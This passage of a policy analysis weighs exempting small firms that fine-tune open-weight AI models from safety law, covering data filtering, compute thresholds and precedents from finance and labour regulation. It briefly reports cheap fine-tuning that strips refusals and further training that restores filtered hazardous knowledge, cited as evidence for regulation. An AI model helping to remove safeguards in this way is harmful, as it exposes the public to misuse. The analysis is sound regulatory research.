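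The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises the same problem for unlearning, since a model that learns well from its instructions can pick up the missing knowledge from them. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is reasonable if the model only repeats a passage, but less convincing if it can combine many papers and explain them to a beginner.

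This is also a problem for laws that apply only when someone fine-tunes a model. The ten-person firm could connect a filtered model to a library of virology papers and change what its product can do without training anything.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as using abusive language or trying to comply with harmful requests. Much specialised knowledge about biological weapons consists of such facts.

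Developers of AI models for biology already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Further training can improve some of Evo 2's sensitive abilities, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, nobody knows how much the filtering achieved.

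Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program or fix an ordinary bug, a model has to read code, work out how it could fail, and test its guesses. A developer could remove all the manuals on attacking software from the training data and still have a model that is good at finding flaws. If the developer removed the underlying skill too, few programmers would want the model. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss supports this, because general weaknesses limited that model's hacking more than a lack of specialised training did.

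The cybersecurity module in Roland and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the matter. It was trained on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers. They did not test whether it could break into computer systems. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

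### What companies do

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, compared how eight AI companies protected their safeguards from fine-tuning. Seven had published the weights of at least one model: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for each of those models. Anthropic, the eighth, had published no weights. It let customers fine-tune only an older, smaller model through Amazon's servers, with safety measures in place.

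The finding doesn't rule out filtering, since OpenAI had removed some biology material from the training data for gpt-oss, one of the seven. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large laboratories could afford thorough filtering but were too secretive for outsiders to know whether they did it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July using evidence up to June 3, again includes protection against fine-tuning among its measures. It adds Mistral, a French company that publishes open weights, and gives it the lowest overall grade. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company said that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. This leaves safety controls to those who modify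 the models, including the small businesses that a size threshold would exempt.

The clearest sign of change since then is Moonshot's statement that it cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data. If that is accurate, a leading open-weight developer has tried to limit a dangerous ability by filtering training data, which is probably harder for hacking than for any other subject.

### What this means for the ten-person firm

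Better protection by original developers would strengthen the case for exempting small firms. If the firm adapted a well-filtered model for insurers, it would probably add little biological risk, even if it never tested the adapted model. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to firms that start with a model whose protection has held up in independent tests. But the public evidence so far comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so a firm using K3.1 Pro could not rely on it.

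Supporters of a capability threshold would want the original developer to test more than the model as released. Testers could also give the model relevant documents and measure how much further training it takes to restore a missing ability. A firm planning to fine-tune the model could then compare its plans with the results. A product for handling insurance claims would raise no concern, but one for vaccine researchers might, because the firm would legitimately train it on virology papers. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, 2.09 million tokens restored the suppressed subject. That is about 1.5 million words, or 300 papers of 5,000 words each, and a specialist firm could easily use more.

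The experiments most strongly support placing duties on original developers. A company that is already training a model can filter the training data at little extra cost, but the ten-person firm can't, because it receives the model after training has finished.

A duty to filter would be less effective if the firm's customers were security consultants, because the firm would then have a commercial reason to restore any hacking skill the original developer had removed. Filtering would make restoring it slower and more expensive, but someone would still have to decide whether the firm must test the resulting model and check who buys it.

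## Whether counting compute can detect a modified model

A regulator has to decide which models warrant expensive tests before seeing any results. It can find very large training runs by counting the operations used in training, but whether it can find a ten-person firm that fine-tunes an open model this way depends almost entirely on whether the law includes the original developer's operations as well as the firm's own.

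### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute the most suitable current metric for identifying models that need further scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check the estimate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, add that compute correlates with developers' financial resources, so a compute threshold concentrates regulation on those with the most money.

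For small modifiers, this last advantage is a weakness. If only rich companies can afford a lot of compute, a threshold on a firm's own compute works much like a threshold on its spending, and it will miss a small modifier for the same reason a revenue threshold does.

A rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making a prediction, and about four more are for working out how to adjust the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula and an alternative based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Either estimate has to be accurate only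 to within 30%.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. The ten-person firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 operations.

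Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the firm achieves 40% of that, the job takes about 420 chip-hours and costs about $1,050 at $2.50 an hour, or $1,700 at $4. One H100 doesn't have enough memory for this model, so the firm would more likely rent eight for a little over two days. LoRA would cut the operations by about a third, because the computer could skip calculating adjustments to the original weights.

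### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the invented model, the one-third threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations, and the firm's job uses one ten-thousandth of that. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on 10 trillion tokens, which would cost about $10.5 million, or three and a half years' revenue. When OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, they imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget. With $1 million, such an attacker could buy less than a tenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

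If the modifier trains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, and the test becomes whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage. But the more compute went into a model, the more a modifier can add without taking on duties. Someone who modified a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations could use 1.9 × 10^26 more, nearly twice California's threshold for a frontier model, and still not count as a provider in the EU.

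If a modifier doesn't know the original model's total compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one that does not. The firm's job would have to be about 5,600 times larger to reach the first figure and 56 times larger to reach the second.

Under the second figure, a modifier could take on a provider's duties because the original developer kept the model's training compute secret. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations. A modifier who knows this can use 3 × 10^24 before becoming a provider, but one who doesn't can use only about a ninetieth of that. This should be uncommon with open-weight models, because a modifier can estimate the original compute from the number of parameters, which anyone can count in the download, and the number of training tokens, which the developer has often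 published.

If the original model poses systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines also acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the test, and present it as a rule for the future. In late August 2026, the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 text of the guidelines.

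At least one company may already have crossed the Commission's threshold, which is one third of the compute used to train the original model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an article on a consultancy's website, mentions a disclosed compute split of one quarter to three quarters. If Cursor's training was the larger part, it used three times as much compute as the original training, or nine times the threshold. The one-third rule can therefore detect a company that retrains an open model on a very large scale.

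It is much less clear that compute indicates how far a small modification has changed a model. The Commission bases the one-third figure on an expectation and cites no experiment. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission's research service, proposes using compute as a stand-in for changes in behaviour only after experiments have shown how well it predicts them. Researchers would apply each common modification method, such as LoRA, to several models, vary the amount of training and measure how the models' abilities change. Pacchiardi and colleagues also stress that adding a skill is much harder than removing one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

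The one-third rule can fail badly when fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. Training Llama 2's largest version on 2 trillion tokens took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations. The fine-tuning that removed nearly all its refusals cost under $200 and used less than a thousandth of the compute that would have made the modifier a provider.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a way to measure changed behaviour directly. Testers give both versions of a model the same multiple-choice questions and calculate

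(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If the two versions agree 90% of the time and chance would produce 60%, the score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and lawmakers would have to decide how low a score makes the model a new one.

The score depends heavily on which questions testers choose. A general set could give a model without refusals a score close to 1, since removing safeguards hardly changed multiple-choice results in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment. Testers would have to include dangerous requests to notice the difference.

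### Counting the whole chain

The alternative is to add the modifier's operations to the original developer's. The table applies both methods to people who modify the invented model, assuming compute costs $2.50 per chip-hour.

| Modifier | Training text | Own operations | Cost | Own total above one third of the original? | Combined total above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million tokens | 6 × 10^17 | $1 | No | Yes |
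| Ten-person firm | 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | $1,050 | No | Yes |
| Team with $1 million | 950 billion tokens | 5.7 × 10^23 | $1 million | No | Yes |
| Company retraining on a large scale | 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | $12.6 million | Yes | Yes |

Counting only the modifier's operations misses everyone except the last company, but a count of the whole chain's operations includes a hobbyist who spent a dollar and used 25 minutes of chip time.

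The Commission uses both methods, for different purposes. When a firm reuses existing weights, the compute used to produce them counts towards the new model's total, but only the firm's own compute determines whether the firm is a provider. The firm can therefore have a model above the EU threshold without having a provider's duties, much as it might under the narrower reading of California's law.

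A whole-chain rule would also greatly increase the number of regulated models. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, counting only those whose own new training run exceeds the threshold. If each of them were open-weight and had 1,000 modified versions, a whole-chain rule would cover about 30,000 more models.

Lawmakers would have to lower the one-third threshold to about one thirty-thousandth to catch the firm. Any threshold low enough to catch the security tool would also catch the claims tool, because training on a billion tokens of insurance claims takes the same number of operations as training on a billion tokens of software attacks. Hacker and Holweg's test of major new risks avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on compute.

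### One model with four totals

In Appenzeller and Perault's example, the Llama model cost DeepSeek under $1,000 or about $1 billion, depending on what one counts. Its training can also be estimated in operations. DeepSeek trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about a million worked examples of reasoning, which came from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. By the formula above, the final run would take 1.7 × 10^21 operations and cost nearer $3,000, which is still very little.

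The inputs took much more compute. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for which of these operations should count. It would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for teacher models and abandoned versions, but not the compute behind free resources that other people have published. For the Llama example, these rules give almost the opposite answer to the Commission's.

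| What counts | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The final run alone | 1.7 × 10^21 | No |
| European Commission: the final run, making the examples, and Llama's training, but not R1's | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Casper and colleagues: DeepSeek's own work, including R1, but not Llama's training | At least 4 × 10^24 | Probably not |
| All of these | 1.03 × 10^25 | Barely |

The last total is so close to the threshold that the permitted 30% error could put it on either side.

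Casper and colleagues leave out free resources because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace and because everybody already has access to the abilities they provide. Under this rule, the ten-person firm counts only its own 6 × 10^20 operations. Casper and colleagues recognise that modest further training can substantially change a very capable model. They mention SB 1047's separate threshold for modified models as one possible response, but make no recommendation for such cases.

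Some of their other rules would make evasion harder. One would count the compute used to train any model the same developer had released within, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and claim that the earlier training did not count. Another would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so a large laboratory could not avoid a threshold by hiring the ten-person firm to do the last stage of training.

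They would also set separate thresholds for compute and cost. Expert-written text is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while model-generated text is cheap but takes a lot of compute. If there were only one threshold, a developer could stay below it by choosing the kind of text that counted less towards it. To avoid discouraging safety work, they would exclude training done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer justified the exclusion in an itemised report.

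A model's compute total also depends on whether research before the final training run counts. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before that run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reaches a similar conclusion. The Commission excludes exploratory research that contributes only through what people learn from it. This is sensible for measuring one model, but a low official total therefore does not show that the model was cheap to develop.

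### Distillation

The Commission does not count the compute used to train a teacher model, which leaves a gap that small firms could use. Suppose the ten-person firm fine-tunes its downloaded model on 4 billion tokens of answers from a much stronger closed model, which took far more compute to train. The fine-tuning takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations and costs about $4,200. The compute used to generate the answers also counts towards the fine-tuned model's total if the answers are not public.

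The answers may cost more than the training. At $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000. A separate cost threshold could cover this purchase when a compute threshold would not, but only if it were set very low.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can give a model broad abilities with several times less compute, and narrow abilities with much less still. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, matching a given score took orders of magnitude less pretraining compute on a set of mathematics problems, but only several times less on a test of graduate-level science.

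The size of the student also limits what it can learn. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks, especially recalling facts. Distillation may therefore teach hacking skills better than detailed knowledge of biology, but the mathematics and science scores aren't enough to show that.

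### Thinking time and better methods

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute leaves out the extra operations this takes. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, though it very probably took less than 10^26 operations to train. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task. Each model might be below the threshold even if the group could do something dangerous.

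Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For the hypothetical model, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 operations and a 100,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^16. The firm could have its model use 100 times as many tokens to work out how to attack a network without adding to the training total.

Training compute has become harder to measure. Pretraining used to take about 99% of it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite observers who put later training at 10% to 20%. They ask whether a regulator should count failed runs that developers restart, or the training of a model that updates itself as people use it. They also ask whether, if a regulated model invents a much more efficient way to train, its compute should count towards every model later trained that way. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be above the threshold in one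 state and below it in another.

Better methods also make any fixed threshold less effective. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A regulator who wanted to keep catching models with that ability would have to lower the threshold. But developers are also training larger models, so a lower threshold would cover many more models, including ordinary ones.

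Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because the present one covers too many older models. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or setting it at a fraction, for example a tenth, of the compute used in the largest known training run. Such a threshold would keep pace with the most advanced models, but it would stop covering a dangerous model once enough stronger ones appeared, even if the older model had become no safer.

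### How much compute is behind the best open models

Developers often don't publish their compute totals, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI identifies models that might be above 10^25 operations partly by checking whether they score at least as high on tests as the weaker models known to exceed that amount. Distillation makes this method less reliable, because it can raise a model's scores without a correspondingly large training run.

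SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for that model, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a small part of the network. The Commission gives its formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For K3, it makes sense to multiply the number of active parameters rather than the total.

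On that basis, K3's training would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion. The Commission's guidelines give examples of much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens. The table assumes 36 trillion tokens for both Kimi models too, and uses Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
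|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 37 billion | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | 6.9 × 10^24 | Probably not | No |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 2.2 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not |

The Kimi figures are rough, and later training and generated data would add to them. Mistakenly using all of K3's parameters would give 6 × 10^26, which is 27 times higher and well above both thresholds.

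K3.1 Pro had far more of this later training than K3. But to reach 10^26 operations, it would have needed about 7.8 × 10^25 more than K3's estimated total, and those additional operations alone would be three and a half times that total. That is possible, but Moonshot has published nothing that establishes it.

If K3 did take fewer than 10^26 operations, it isn't a frontier model under the American state laws. The dispute over whose compute counts in California would then make no difference to a firm that fine-tuned K3 for $1,000, because even the combined total would be too low. Moonshot would have no duties for K3 either. K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so a threshold that leaves it out would be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, even before anyone modifies it.

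### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only to pick out models for a closer look, so a model above it may still turn out to be harmless. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has devised a better proxy based on a model's technical properties.

Mistakes in a first filter can be acceptable if there is a way to correct them. If the filter catches a harmless model, the main consequence is an unnecessary test. If it misses a dangerous one, regulators need another way to cover it, such as the EU's power to designate a model because of its capabilities. California has no comparable power to cover a capable model that took fewer than 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, which could reveal a distilled model, an unusually efficient one or a false report.

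Erben and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies should identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing. This could help regulators find undeclared pretraining runs, but eight chips rented for two days would not stand out.

Compute therefore works much better for choosing which original models to test than for choosing which modifiers to regulate. A regulator could use compute and public test scores to select K3 for a full evaluation. The ten-person firm would only have to name the model it started from, without estimating anyone's compute.

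The firm's own total could not then be proof that its changes were minor. Its billion tokens are more than three times the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore missing biology knowledge to filtered models. Removing refusals can take far less. An exemption for small amounts of fine-tuning would cover most harmless modifications but also most of the dangerous ones a small team can afford, so the regulator would still need to know what the firm trained on and how the model's refusals had changed.

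## How exemptions have worked in other risk law

Governments exempted small firms from safety, labour and financial rules long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. Economists have studied when such exemptions make sense, and some exemptions have lasted long enough for researchers to measure their effects. Other laws, such as those on dangerous chemicals and germs, apply based on what someone holds, largely regardless of the holder's size.

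### When relief for small firms makes sense

In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) built an early model of lighter rules for smaller firms. In their model, a regulator taxes firms for the harm they do to others, and collecting the tax creates paperwork for both sides. If the paperwork burdens small firms more for their size, lighter treatment can sometimes leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

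*Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) extends this reasoning to regulation in general. Like the supporters of AI exemptions, Bradford starts from fixed costs. The paper cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, about 60% more than larger firms did. Such estimates are rough, partly because firms have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs in surveys.

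In the simplest version of Bradford's model, a rule costs a firm a fixed amount F plus an amount aS that grows with its size S. The public benefit of applying the rule to that firm is bS. Exempting the firm is worthwhile if the cost exceeds the benefit, which happens when

S < F / (b − a)

Suppose a rule costs each firm $50,000 plus 0.1% of its revenue, and prevents harm worth 1% of that revenue. The benefit exceeds the cost only for firms with revenue above $50,000 / 0.009, or about $5.6 million. The ten-person firm, with revenue of $3 million, would pay $53,000 to prevent $30,000 of harm, so lawmakers should exempt it.

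This result depends on the benefit falling to zero as the firm shrinks. Bradford thinks almost all regulation works this way. A minimum wage helps five people at a firm with five workers and 1,000 at a firm with 1,000, and a filter on the chimney of a closed factory helps nobody.

A powerful AI model may not fit this pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety check on the ten-person firm's model reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by one in 10,000. The check would be worth an average of $100,000 a year, nearly twice what it costs, regardless of the firm's revenue. But if attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere, the check might reduce the chance by only one in 100,000. It would then be worth $10,000, less than it costs, and lawmakers should exempt the firm. An exemption adds little risk to the public if smaller firms can do less harm, or if the rule would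 prevent little harm anyway. Otherwise, it can add substantial risk.

Bradford advises basing a size threshold on whatever makes the rule more valuable, such as hours worked for a minimum wage, money raised for a rule on selling shares, or the quantity discharged for a pollution rule. Sales can stand in for pollution if the two rise and fall together. For a modified model, revenue would be a good stand-in for danger only if firms that earned more from their models also tended to create more of it.

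Exemptions add costs because regulators have to check which firms qualify, firms have to find out whether they do, and some firms stay small to keep the exemption. Bradford therefore recommends an exemption only if its savings exceed these costs, and concludes that only some exemptions pass this test.

Bradford also rejects the argument that lawmakers should exempt small firms simply to keep them in business. Big companies buy, build and deliver more cheaply than small ones, and economists don't usually want governments to cancel those advantages. If a firm can't afford to prevent the harm it causes, and the harm is larger than the cost of preventing it, the public gains when the firm closes.

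Small firms could also merge instead of closing. In one of Bradford's examples, a rule costs each of five small firms 100 and brings a benefit of only 90 per firm, which seems to justify exempting them all. If the five merged at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350. The total cost would then be 400 for a benefit of 450, so the rule would be worth applying. Small firms can get some of the same saving without merging by hiring an outside specialist who spreads the work over many clients.

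### When small firms do more than their share of harm

The law professor Richard Pierce argued in 1998 that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. For example, if a firm is one-hundredth the size of another but does a tenth as much harm, regulating it is worth ten times as much relative to its size.

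Bradford replies that some exemption is still efficient under this assumption, because the smallest firms do almost no harm but would still pay the fixed cost. Pierce's argument therefore supports a lower size threshold, but not ending the exemption altogether. Bradford adds that Pierce considers only whether a rule's total benefits exceed its total costs. A rule can meet that test and still be improved by exempting the firms for which its costs exceed its benefits.

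Evidence on whether small firms are more harmful is mixed. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) suggests that big business may be better for the environment. On workplace safety, however, the Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief* reports that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found fewer deaths at sites owned by small businesses than at sites of the same size owned by medium-sized companies. Regulators had put both kinds of site in the same category because they considered only the size of the site, not the size of the firm.

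An exemption can also make small firms more harmful. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that dangerous work tends to move to exempt firms. He cites American research suggesting that production shifted to new, small plants that inspectors rarely visited, and that this increased air pollution. The newsletter Out of Control warns that the same shift could happen in AI.

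Kaplow adds that a standard reason for regulating in advance is that lawsuits work poorly against firms that can't pay damages, yet the firms least able to pay are often exempt.

In Kaplow's model, an exemption can also reduce total harm when a firm cuts production to qualify for it. Suppose a regulated factory makes 100 units that each do $2 of harm, for a total of $200. If it cuts production to 40 units to escape the rule, each unit does $4 of harm, but the total falls to $160.

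A firm that limits its output to keep an exemption does less harm only if harm falls with output. If a ten-person firm turned away customers to stay below a revenue threshold but published its modified weights, its revenue would fall, yet anyone could still use the model.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known study of a size threshold comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council (a body that represents staff), share profits with employees and meet several other obligations. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that far more French firms reported 49 employees than 50 between 1995 and 2007.

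Garicano and colleagues used this gap to estimate what the rules cost. In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In France it drops abruptly at 50 workers and stays lower than expected above that size, as if each worker there had become more expensive. They estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the difference comes from unemployment. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because they avoided the rules and could hire at slightly lower wages.

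*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products grew. It estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%.

These estimates now look less secure, because many of the firms that reported 49 employees had more. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the headcount on companies' tax returns with payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. The spike at 49 appeared only in the tax returns. The share of firms that reported fewer workers than they had on their payroll jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers became more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as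 careless counting.

Firms could under-report with little risk because the headcount on the tax return didn't affect their tax, so inspectors had little reason to check it. But it was often the only figure that unions and employees could see. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49. Many firms above the threshold had apparently avoided the obligations by misstating their size, so a calculation that assumes they all complied may misjudge what the rules cost. Garicano and colleagues tested their results against various kinds of evasion and found they held up, but Askenazy and colleagues advise caution about this whole group of estimates.

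The French studies also measure costs but leave out most benefits. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful*, a plain-language account of the 2016 research, reports no sign that people accepted lower wages to work at firms covered by the rules. Workers may not have valued the protections much, or French wages may be too rigid to show that they did.

The clearest lesson for AI is that revenue is harder to misstate than a headcount nobody verifies, because tax authorities and investors both care about it. Companies can still split up to stay under a threshold, as some French firms did, which is a good reason for California's law to count the revenue of affiliates. But the French case is a poor guide to the danger of exempting small teams that modify AI models. A works council at a firm with 49 people would serve only those 49, so the firm's size limits what the public loses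 through the exemption.

### Small listed companies and their auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's check, but not from the managers' assessment.

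GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the auditing office of Congress, describes two later changes that enlarged the exemption. A company with up to $700 million in publicly held shares is exempt if its annual revenue is below $100 million. This rule is meant for businesses such as biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before selling anything. A newly listed "emerging growth company" with revenue below $1.235 billion can be exempt for up to five years.

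GAO examined the audit fees of 96 companies from 2019 to 2023. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then generally levelled off. An increase of $219,000 would equal 7% of the ten-person firm's revenue, although a firm that small would rarely be on a stock exchange.

GAO also looked at 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct accounts they had already published. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 26 (59%) of the 44 companies that needed an auditor's check. The difference is consistent with the check improving controls, but most of the checked companies also reported ineffective ones.

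GAO acknowledges that neither sample represents all listed companies. The second contains only companies that had already made a serious mistake, so it can't show how often exempt companies make one. Exempt companies are also smaller and may have weaker controls for that reason alone. GAO also cites broader evidence from its 2013 report, *Internal Controls*, which is more useful because it compares rates. Exempt companies generally corrected their accounts at a higher rate than companies that had to have the check.

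Research that Kaplow cites comes closer to separating the effect of the exemption from the effect of size. One study found that companies stayed small to avoid the stricter rules. Another found that the accounts of companies below the threshold became less reliable relative to those of companies just above it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* also describes American listed companies clustering around market-value thresholds.

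Officials have not agreed on whether the exemption is justified. In 2011 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, studied whether to extend it to somewhat larger companies. Claims Journal (2011) reports that they found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection for investors. Ho's *New SEC Leadership Will Likely Exempt More Companies From Section 404(b)* reports that the SEC's acting chair, Mark Uyeda, called in 2025 for a rethink of which companies need the check. The accounting firm Schneider Downs lists objections to the exemption, including the concern that exempt companies take longer to fix weak controls. The firm also notes that audit fees are easier to count than the losses an audit prevents. Any test for dangerous AI capabilities would present the same difficulty.

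A company's size limits how much its investors can lose. If the accounts of a company with $50 million in publicly held shares turn out to be worthless, its shareholders can lose up to $50 million. Congress could accept somewhat less reliable accounts at small companies because the resulting losses would also be small.

### Banks below $250 billion

Bank regulation shows what can happen when a firm's size is a poor measure of the harm it could cause. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 raised that threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve loosened many of those rules for banks in that range.

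Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups and their investors, grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

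Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own role, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review first blamed the bank's managers and board for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors had been slow to recognise problems and to insist that the bank fix them. When it failed, the bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that the looser rules and a policy shift towards less assertive supervision had made effective supervision harder.

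Before 2019, a bank of Silicon Valley Bank's size had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The looser 2019 rules exempted the bank from this requirement. According to a calculation in the review, under the old version it would have been about 9% short of the required amount in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would have had to hold more such assets or change its business earlier.

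But the review can't show that the old rules would have saved the bank. A reserve designed to cover a month of withdrawals might still have run out when customers tried to withdraw most of their money in two days. The official stress tests at the time used crisis scenarios in which interest rates fell, so an earlier test might have missed the main danger. The review covers only one bank, and the institution that wrote the rules also judged their effects. There is good evidence that the exemption removed a warning sign, but only weak evidence that it caused the collapse.

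Even so, the failure contradicted the assumption behind the $250 billion threshold, that a bank below it was small enough to fail without endangering others. Within days, regulators decided that the threat to the financial system justified protecting all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the usual insurance limit. The damage depended less on the bank's total assets than on how quickly its customers, who knew one another and held large uninsured deposits, could withdraw their money.

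The banking rules also lagged behind growth. They used average assets over four quarters and then gave banks time to adjust, so Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced its first official stress test under them until 2024. SB 53 creates a similar delay for AI developers by using revenue from the preceding calendar year. A small firm's AI capabilities can change much faster than a bank's balance sheet, because the firm can replace a weak model with a near-frontier one in an afternoon.

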